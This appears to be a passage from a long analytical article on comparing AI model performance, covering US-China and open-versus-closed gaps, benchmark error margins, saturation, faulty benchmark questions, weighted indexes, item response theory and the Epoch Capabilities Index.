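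Another error concerns how many companies are level. According to UNU's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, an article from the United Nations University, Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek were all within 25 points of each other. Stanford HAI's list contradicts this:

| Company | Rating, March 2026 | Points behind Anthropic | Anthropic's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
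| Anthropic | 1,503 | | |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 | 51.2% |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 | 51.3% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 | 53.2% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 | 61.2% |

Only the first four companies are within 25 points, and all four are American. The misreading adds the two Chinese companies to the leading group, which hides the US-China gap that people consult the Index to find. The list also isn't a ranking of the top six, since it omits ByteDance (1,464 points) and Z.ai (1,454), which both scored higher than Alibaba.

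The Next Web also reported that performance on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Those figures are percentages of a human baseline, not the share of tasks solved. In the same chapter, Stanford HAI reports a score of about 77% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of September 2025.

Later in 2026, news reports gave a different series of percentages, from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites a gap of 15% early in the year, 9% in May and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the firm's June figure and mentions LiveBench, a ranking based on benchmark scores, which may be the source of the data. These figures can't extend the Stanford series, because the combined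 series would show China falling from 2.7% behind in March to 9% behind in May, while Bloomberg Intelligence was describing a rapid catch-up.

### Whether the gap has "effectively closed"

Stanford HAI warns that developers use nonstandard prompts, test questions can leak into training data, and some widely used benchmarks contain many faulty questions, among other problems. It also assumes that companies report their own models' results accurately, although outside testers have sometimes measured lower scores. These problems affect the 2025 edition's comparison more than the 39-point gap, because Arena collects its own votes on new prompts.

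Arena voters may not always prefer the correct answer, and Stanford HAI recommends treating the ratings as a complement to other evidence. It also cites Singh and others (2025), who argue that companies can test variants of a model on the site before choosing one, that some companies get more of the site's data than others, and that training on this data raises scores on tests derived from Arena. If American and Chinese companies benefited unequally from these advantages, the true gap could be larger or smaller than 39 points.

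The 39-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if Dola-Seed had only the 1,000 votes that Arena requires, its margin of error would be about 22 points. Opus 4.6's margin would add little to that, so the gap would still exceed the combined margin.

The best argument for calling the gap "effectively closed" is how much it shrank. Voters preferred the best American model at least 85% of the time in May 2023 and 56% of the time in March 2026. Someone using both models for ordinary chats might not notice which was better.

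But the gap was wider in March 2026 than a year earlier, and the published figures give little support to the claim that the two countries "traded the lead multiple times". On one page, the chapter puts DeepSeek five points behind in February 2025, and on the next it describes DeepSeek as having "matched and surpassed" the top American systems that month. The web page for Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes the same chart with the words "U.S. models lead throughout". China may have led briefly between the dates on the chart, and a five-point gap may well have been a statistical tie, but neither would mean that the lead changed hands repeatedly.

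The comparison also depends on one Chinese model. Of the 15 highest-rated models in the chapter's March 2026 chart, 14 were American and one, Dola-Seed, was Chinese.

Finally, "AI model performance" covers much more than Arena measures. Weeks after the Arena figures, CAISI's technical tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Stanford's own summary of the Index, which Rogelberg quotes, contains the weaker claim that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". That is a fair description of the votes on Arena, but not of technical ability in general.

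## Judging a gap on one benchmark: chance, ceilings and floors

Suppose model A answers 95% of a benchmark's questions correctly and model B answers 92%. The difference could be luck. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 graduate-level science questions, so a 3-point lead there is a difference of about six questions.

### How large a gap luck can produce

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates the standard error of the difference between two scores by taking the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, the same way the margins of two Arena ratings are combined. On 198 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points for A, 1.9 points for B and 2.5 points for the difference. Multiplying the last figure by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.8 points, so the true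 gap could be anything from a 1.8-point lead for B to a 7.8-point lead for A.

Published gaps are often about this small. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 96% and Opus 4.6 at 91% on GPQA-Diamond. If each model answered each question once, the margin is 4.8 points, which the 5-point gap barely exceeds. HumanEval, the programming benchmark in Stanford's 2025 report, has 164 problems, so the American lead of 3.7 points at the end of 2024 amounted to six problems. If both models scored around 90%, the margin was about 6.5 points. The 31.6-point lead a year earlier was far too large to be due to chance.

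### Comparing the models question by question

Combining the standard errors in this way treats the two scores as unrelated. In practice, both models take the same test and tend to fail many of the same questions. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap, so Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question first and then the standard error of those differences. Here are three ways in which A could end up six questions ahead of B:

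| Only A is right | Only B is right | Gap in points | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The first row is about what one would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. The gap is larger than the margin only in the last row. Comparing the results to coin tosses leads to the same conclusion. Ten tosses of a fair coin split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, but six tosses all land the same way only 3% of the time.

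Outsiders can rarely do this calculation, because developers mostly publish averages and not the result on each question. Miller asks them to also publish the correlation between the two models' results. If that correlation were 0.5, in the middle of the range in Miller's illustrations, the margin would fall from 4.8 to 3.5 points, so a 3-point lead on 198 questions would still be inconclusive.

### Repeated runs, related questions and long rankings

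Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Chandrahas (2026) reports in *evalci* that a model's score can change more between runs than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. In Miller's example, a test with 198 questions and one run per model would detect a true gap 80% of the time only if the gap were at least 13.2 points. With ten runs per model, that threshold falls to 7.5 points. On the same assumptions, even unlimited runs would only reduce it to about 6.6 points, because the choice of questions is also partly luck. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point gap, even with no randomness in the answers.

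Some benchmarks have fewer independent questions than they seem to. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 school mathematics problems, each in several languages, and a model that understands a problem in French will probably understand it in German. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error almost doubled. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled.

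Ranking many models also makes it more likely that some gaps will look significant by luck. Nine models form 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, about two pairs would differ "significantly" at the usual 5% level. When Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and corrected for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extended Miller's method to any number of models and tried it on six, using 1,497 questions from the harder MMLU-Pro. Claims about which model beat which were supported only when the analysis both compared the models question by question and corrected for multiple comparisons.

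*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a study of how well models identify the meaning of ambiguous words, gives each model a range of possible ranks, much as Arena does. The study calculates each range by ranking the models again on many random samples of the benchmark's questions.

### Why gaps shrink near 0% and 100%

A gap that is clearly not luck can still be misleading about the size of a lead. Suppose that the stronger model always has an advantage of one log-odds unit, which means that its odds of answering correctly are 2.72 times the weaker model's. This is slightly less than the threefold advantage of Opus 4.6 over DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale. The same advantage produces very different gaps:

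| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap in points | Margin on 198 questions | Questions needed for the gap to exceed the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.3% | 3.3 | 3.7 | 250 |
| 20% | 40.5% | 20.5 | 8.8 | 37 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 9.3 | 32 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 11.6 | 6.8 | 68 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 3.6 | 260 |

The table, read from top to bottom, also shows what happens on one benchmark if both models improve at the same pace. The gap grows from 3 points to 23 and then shrinks to 3 again, although the leader's advantage never changes. Someone who began watching when the models scored 50% and 73% would conclude that the follower had almost caught up. A shrinking gap on an old benchmark is weak evidence of catching up, because it would appear even if the lead stayed constant. A small gap on a very hard new benchmark is equally weak evidence that two models are close.

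The score gap and its margin of error both shrink near the ends of the scale, but the gap shrinks faster. Detecting the same advantage therefore takes about eight times as many questions at 95% as at 50%.

The table assumes that all questions are equally hard. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, and a few very hard ones can distinguish two models that both score above 90%. The comparison then depends on those few questions, so chance affects it more.

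MMLU-Pro is a real example of a compressed scale. In early 2026, Stanford HAI found that the top 15 models scored between 87.0% and 91.2%, and took this as a sign of how competitive the frontier was. The first model's odds of answering correctly were 1.54 times those of the 15th, which in the middle of the scale would be a gap of 11 points, not 4. With over 12,000 questions, the margin of error on a gap between two models is about 0.8 points, so the first model was ahead of the 15th by more than chance would explain. Many neighbours in the ranking were 0.1 points apart, which is too small to show which was better. On ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, the top 15 results at about the same time ranged from 38.5% to 84.6%. Some of these came from one model at different settings, and the benchmark tests a different ability, but it clearly had far more room to separate the leaders.

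### How common saturation is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rated 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. It distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are just as hard to tell apart but score poorly, so a better kind of model may later spread the scores out again.

Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap. They calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, so a benchmark with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. This stops a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it also means a gap can count as noise when an ordinary test would find it significant. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of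 five, though the order from least to most saturated barely changed. The comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the figure of 29 out of 60, which is rough.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of the benchmarks from the previous two years were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference by itself was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions. Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping the questions private did not prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence, but the result is plausible because models can reach the top of a private test by getting better at the task.

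### Faulty questions lower the ceiling

Some benchmark questions have wrong answer keys or several defensible answers. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, is to find the value of a $20,000 car after three years if its price falls by 21% a year. The answer key subtracts $4,200 three times and gets $7,400, but each year's 21% should be taken from the price at the start of that year, which gives about $9,860. Grading software can also mark correct answers wrong. On another GSM8K problem, it accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

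Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found both examples by searching the results of many models for odd patterns. A question may be faulty if models that do well on the rest of the test tend to fail it while weaker ones pass it. The team applied this method to nine benchmarks and had reviewers, most of them specialists, check the 50 most suspicious questions in each.

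Stanford HAI's 2026 report presents the results as rates of invalid questions, from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K. Stanford HAI almost certainly misread counts as percentages. Truong and colleagues printed the number of faulty questions out of 50 beside each bar of their chart, so 42 means 84%, the highest rate they report. Stanford HAI's list also includes 9%, 23% and 31%, which are impossible with 50 questions because each question is 2% of the total. The correct range is 4% to 84%, and it applies only to questions that already looked suspicious.

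The rate for a whole benchmark is much lower. Earlier reviewers marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions (about 9%) as ambiguous or having a wrong answer key, and Truong and colleagues found 16 more. They also give a figure of about 5% from the earlier review. When they also counted grading errors, about 30 of the first 100 questions were faulty, but 28 of those were grading errors, which better software can fix.

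Even a few per cent of wrong answer keys matters when the best models make few mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the keys are wrong, and that models A and B would score 98% and 95% on a corrected test. If both lose every mark on the faulty questions, A gets 93.1% and B gets 90.3%. The gap in points is almost the same, but A's advantage in odds falls from a factor of 2.6 to 1.5, so converting the scores to odds understates A's true lead. If B, but not A, gives the key's wrong answer on a quarter of the faulty questions, B's score rises to 91.5% and the gap falls to 1.6 points.

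Corrections can also reorder a ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before the faulty questions were fixed and second afterwards. Faulty tests affect programming benchmarks too. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis of SWE-bench Verified that found many of the tasks models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working code. When scores on such a benchmark stop rising, the models may have no valid tasks left to solve.

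### From floor to ceiling in months: ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. A model earns credit for each level it completes, based on how many actions it took compared with a fairly efficient human player. The ratio is squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets 25% of the credit.

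In March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. Opus 4.6 had five times Grok's score, but the difference in play was tiny. The test set for these models has 55 games, and completing the first level of a five-level game as efficiently as the human player adds 0.12 percentage points to the total. Opus 4.6's whole score was therefore worth about four opening levels. Those levels are deliberately easy, and random play sometimes beats them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.18% for Opus 4.7, about a third of its predecessor's score. That drop is more likely to be noise than a real decline.

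The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by the summer, about four times the previous record. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for that model on the standard setup, and in November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3%. The benchmark separated models best during these months, when the leading scores were between about 30% and 70%. Even then, how close scores were to the ceiling depended on the test settings, since GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a similar adapter. With the adapter, the top scores had gone from floor to ceiling in about six months.

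Scores on other hard tests are also climbing quickly toward the maximum. On Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of expert questions, Stanford HAI recorded a rise from under 10% to 38.3% in a year. The winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest, where teams submit their own systems, rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to Faisal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

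When researchers replace an exhausted benchmark with a harder one, a gap between models can reappear. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) uses a different set of benchmarks for each of three periods since 2022. On the first set, which includes GSM8K and HumanEval, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 came within 1.4 points of OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024. On the second set, which includes harder mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek's next model, R1, started 12.1 points behind the closed frontier. Cloutier and colleagues attribute the new gap to a real advance, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A comparison using only the old benchmarks would have missed most of this lead because they were too easy to measure the advance.

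### Which benchmarks to use and which to drop

A benchmark is most useful for comparing two leaders when the weaker one scores above about 20% and the stronger one below about 80%. Within that range, an advantage of one log-odds unit produces a gap of at least 20 points, which is detectable with a few dozen questions. Smaller gaps require more questions, with a thousand or more needed for a 3-point gap. If reviewers have found that 10% of the questions are faulty, the real ceiling is about 90%, and the 80% limit should be lowered accordingly.

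When leading models score between 80% and 90%, a benchmark can still help compare them if it is large and has few faulty questions, but the gap should be measured in odds as well as percentage points. When they score above 90%, it is usually best to leave the benchmark out of the comparison, and certainly once the stronger model's error rate is close to the share of faulty questions. The benchmark may still separate weaker models. If its questions are sound and cover the task well, two scores of 98% also suggest that both models can do the task.

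When every leading model scores below about 5%, the benchmark should stay out of the ranking until scores rise. The order of four models that all score below 1% is not important, though a jump from 1% to 30% is important news about the model that made it.

The choice of which benchmarks to keep should depend on the level of the scores and the quality of the questions, never on the size of the gap, because keeping only the benchmarks with large gaps will almost always show a large lead. The same limits also have to apply to every benchmark in the comparison, including those on which the favoured model is ahead.

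## Combining many benchmarks into one capability score

Even carefully chosen benchmarks usually rank some models differently. Researchers combine the scores in two main ways. A weighted average multiplies each score by a chosen weight and adds up the products. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together from a table of results. IRT comes from educational testing, where it is used to compare students who took different exams.

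### Weighted averages

Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 50 in mathematics, while model B scores 70 and 65 (the numbers are invented). The weights decide which one wins:

| Weight of coding | Weight of mathematics | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 71 | 68.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 68 | 68 |
| 50% | 50% | 65 | 67.5 |

The test results can't settle which weights are right, because that depends on what people want the models to do.

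The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October 2026, knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter:

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Private | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Business projects with files to produce | 15% | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
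| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | No | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source programs | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 10% | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a command line | 15% | No | GPT-6 Astra |
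| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | Yes | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, scored for accuracy and for not inventing answers | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert questions | 10% | No | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57. That lead depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Opus 5.5 was four percentage points ahead of Astra on FrontierCode and four behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving FrontierCode's 15% weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would have shifted the gap by 1.2 points in Astra's favor, enough to erase a one-point lead.

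The lead could also be luck, since Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks and the physics test only 40. Applying the standard-error formula to each test except AA-Briefcase and combining the results by weight gives a margin of roughly 3 points for one model's total. The margin for the difference between two models is about 4 points if their mistakes are unrelated.

Some results need converting before they can go into an average. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-like rating, which Artificial Analysis turns into a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A 100-point rating lead adds 5 percentage points to the test score and 0.75 points to the index. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would add 1.5 points to the index, so the choice of divisor affects how much the test counts, just as its weight does.

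A weighted average also requires a result on every test. When one is missing, the publisher has to wait for it or use an estimate. A benchmark on which every leading model scores near the maximum adds almost the same amount to each total. If they all score 98% on a test with a 10% weight, it adds 9.8 points to each total, and only the other 90% of the index can separate them. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA-Diamond for this reason in September 2026.

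### How item response theory fits a score

CAISI uses the simplest form of IRT, which has one parameter for each task:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 95% when it is three units higher. The difference θ − δ is the log-odds of success.

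The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that placed models and benchmarks on one numerical scale (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). Its formula predicts a model's average score on a whole benchmark and adds a slope:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

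| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A steep benchmark such as ARC-AGI separates models sharply, but only over a narrow range of ability, while WeirdML separates them less sharply over a wider range.

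Fitting starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each task or benchmark, with blanks where there is no result. The software gives every model a provisional ability and every test a provisional difficulty, then uses the formula to predict each result in the table. It compares the predictions with the real results, adjusts the abilities and difficulties to make the real results more probable, and repeats until further changes no longer help. The same process estimates the ECI's slopes.

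Someone then has to choose a zero point and a unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

CAISI's fit gives a single best estimate of each ability, with an error margin. Epoch AI uses a Bayesian fit, which produces many plausible sets of values. A model's ECI is the average of its plausible values, and the published 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

### Missing results and exhausted benchmarks

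An invented example shows how IRT handles missing scores. Model A scores 88% on an old test and 50% on a new one. Those scores correspond to log-odds of about 2 and 0, so the new test is two units harder. Model B has taken only the new test. It scored 73%, or log-odds of about 1, so B is one unit more able than A. The formula then predicts that B would score 95% on the old test. With enough overlapping results, the fit can compare models that have no test in common.

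CAISI used this method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro to estimate one cybersecurity score from a subset of the tasks. The method works less well when scores are not missing by accident. If developers publish only their best results, it will overestimate their models. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish bad scores as readily as good ones.

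An IRT fit can include exhausted benchmarks because they have little influence on the strongest models' scores. In CAISI's formula, the information a result gives about ability is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. A task that a model solves 98% of the time gives about a thirteenth as much information as one it solves half the time. Exhausted benchmarks still help place weaker models and connect those models to newer ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) keeps MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam in the fit as "historical benchmarks", although neither is in CAISI's current test suite.

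Epoch AI includes a model only if it has enough informative results, meaning at least four scores between 10% and 90% after an adjustment that puts the benchmarks on a common scale. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0% or 100%.

IRT scores still depend on how benchmarks are weighted. CAISI sets the weights openly, giving each of its five fields equal weight and each benchmark equal weight within its field. In the ECI, the weights come from the data, because benchmarks whose scores rise steeply and consistently with capability constrain the fit more. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count for about seven times as much in scoring a model whose capability is near their shared difficulty. Epoch AI still chooses which benchmarks to include, and a field with many benchmarks will have more influence on the general score.

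### What a point means

On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving the same task. The log-odds of solving a task are the model's ability minus the task's difficulty (θ − δ), so the difficulty cancels out when two models attempt the same task, leaving only the difference in ability. CAISI scales that difference so that 400 points equal the logarithm of 10. A 200-point lead therefore multiplies the odds by the square root of 10, about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three.

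The factor applies to the odds of solving each task, not to a benchmark's average score. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and a weaker model solves 95% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. A stronger model with 14 times the odds on every task would solve 99.6% of the easy tasks and 42% of the hard ones, for an average of 71%. The odds calculated from the two averages differ by a factor of only 2.5. This is one reason GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means 14 times the odds on each task, looks smaller in a table of percentages.

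Arena's scale also uses 400 points for tenfold odds, but those are the odds of winning a vote against another model, so a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of votes. On CAISI's scale, the models attempt tasks separately and often both succeed. If the weaker model solves a kind of task 99% of the time, a model 400 points higher solves it 99.9% of the time. Exactly one of them succeeds on only about 1% of those tasks. When only one succeeds, the odds are 10 to 1 that it is the stronger model, provided their mistakes are otherwise unrelated.

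The same ECI gain changes a model's odds of success by different amounts on different benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own slope. Ten points multiply the odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and by 2.2 on WeirdML. For a model scoring near 50% on the benchmark, one ECI point adds about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. ECI's zero point is arbitrary, as Arena's is, so a model scoring 161 can't be called 0.6% more capable than one scoring 160.

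Known differences between models make a gap in ECI points easier to interpret. The scale is defined so that GPT-5 scores 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When the index launched, 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete, as measured by the research group METR. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, one point is a little under four weeks of progress.

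### Who leads the ECI

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place on the ECI with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had taken the lead for the first time in over a year. But in Epoch AI's table from that spring, GPT-5.5 Pro's estimate was 159.35, with an interval from about 156 to 167. Fable 5's score was well inside that range, so the two models were effectively tied.

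Overlapping intervals are only a rough test of whether one model leads another. In the same table, nearly every interval extends much further above the estimate than below it: 8 points above and 4 below for GPT-5.5 Pro, and 8 above and 3 below for Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that much of the uncertainty is about the scale as a whole, which would shift both models' scores together and leave the gap between them unchanged. With a Bayesian fit, a better test is to count how often one model scores above the other across the plausible sets of values.

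Scores also move when Epoch AI adds results and fits the index again. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By 23 October, Fable 5.1 had 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It had gained two points, twice the lead that made news in June. Gemini 4 Argon also had 166, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. The two newest leaders are Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

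### How a revision quadrupled the open-weight gap

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index changed the gap between open and closed models far more than any ordinary release does. Under version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5, the best open-weight models were 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 12 points behind, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

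Artificial Analysis doesn't name the two models behind the 3-point gap, so a change of models could explain part of the increase. There was little time for such a change, because Sebastian Raschka's gallery of models preserves version 4.3.2 scores published on 24 October, three days before the new version.

Most of the new gap comes from four tests. Multiplying the difference on each test by its weight shows how much it adds:

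| Test | Change in version 5 | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | New | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | Revised | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | New | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Revised | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

These four benchmarks account for at least 11 of the 12 points, and Artificial Analysis added or revised all four in version 5. Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Artificial Analysis kept from the previous version.

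Part of the increase comes from harder questions, which spread all scores further apart. For the physics test, the firm started with 70 problems and removed 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. If Opus 5.5 and Kimi both solved all 30, their 16-point gap on the remaining 40 would be about 9 points on the full set.

A model's scores at different effort settings roughly show how much the new version stretches the scale. The difference between low and maximum effort grew from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The same stretching would turn a 3-point gap into one of 4 to 6 points. The rest of the 12-point gap probably reflects abilities that count for more in the new version, especially long scientific and programming tasks with tools.

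Private questions are a less likely explanation for most of the change, even though they make up 60% of the new index and should reduce any advantage from training on the test. Two public benchmarks, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, account for nearly 7 of the 12 points.

The wider gap doesn't mean that open-weight models got worse in October, because version 5 uses a different mix of tasks from the version that produced the 3-point gap. Version 5 is the better guide for someone who wants a model to carry out scientific work on a computer. The 3-point gap that Mozilla reported for 1 September came from a still earlier version, so it can't be compared with the 12-point gap to show a trend. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time on one scale.

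### Whether one number hides too much

The main objection to all these indexes is that a single number conceals how uneven a model's abilities are. Six models came first on at least one of the nine tests in version 5. Kimi scored highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but was 12 points behind overall. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

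Epoch AI also publishes separate ECIs for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as the general one. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, though its general ECI was two points lower than Astra's, according to Lee.

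Such differences can last for years. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Anthropic's models did better on software benchmarks than their general scores would predict. Their weakness in math may be shrinking, since the math scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

Defenders of a single score reply that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. CAISI's results support this. Its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 give measured scores for six models from the first half of 2026 on both PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and CTF-Archive, a set of cybersecurity challenges:

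| Model | PortBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 80% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 71% |
| Opus 4.8 | 61% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 60% | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 41% | 32% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Six models are a small sample and both tests involve programming, so the correlation between less similar abilities could well be lower. Still, the ECI's separate scores also suggest that different abilities are closely correlated. Astra's mathematics and software scores differ from its general score by 4 and 2 points respectively, while the best models' general scores have risen by about 40 points since GPT-4.

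But a strong correlation across a wide range of models doesn't settle the order of two models with close scores. In CAISI's table, only the top two models change places, and a claim about leadership would compare those two. Mythos Preview leads on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 leads on CTF-Archive.

The general score is therefore good evidence of which model leads in a given field only when the gap is large. A difference of 20 ECI points is far larger than the usual differences between fields, so the stronger model will probably be ahead in most of them. With a difference of two or three points, which model is ahead can depend on the field. Someone who used the general score to choose between Astra and Fable 5.1 for software work would have picked the weaker model.

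## Converting a score gap into months of lag

In the first months of 2026, the gap between open-weight and closed models averaged 8 points on the ECI. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 31 points behind on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The two scales have different units, so comparing the gaps requires a common unit, such as months. Epoch AI put the first gap at four months, and Raschka put the second at about three.

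A lag in months can also be added to a forecast date. A forecaster who expects the leading company to reach some capability in March 2027, and who thinks its rivals are six months behind, can predict September for the rivals. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) uses months this way. In its scenario, the competitors of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, are 3 to 9 months behind in late 2025, and the leading Chinese company is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026. That six-month lag is between two real estimates for spring 2026, Epoch AI's four months for open-weight models and CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

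Adding six months to a date assumes that the follower will cover the distance as quickly as the leader did, which may be wrong.

### Looking back and looking ahead

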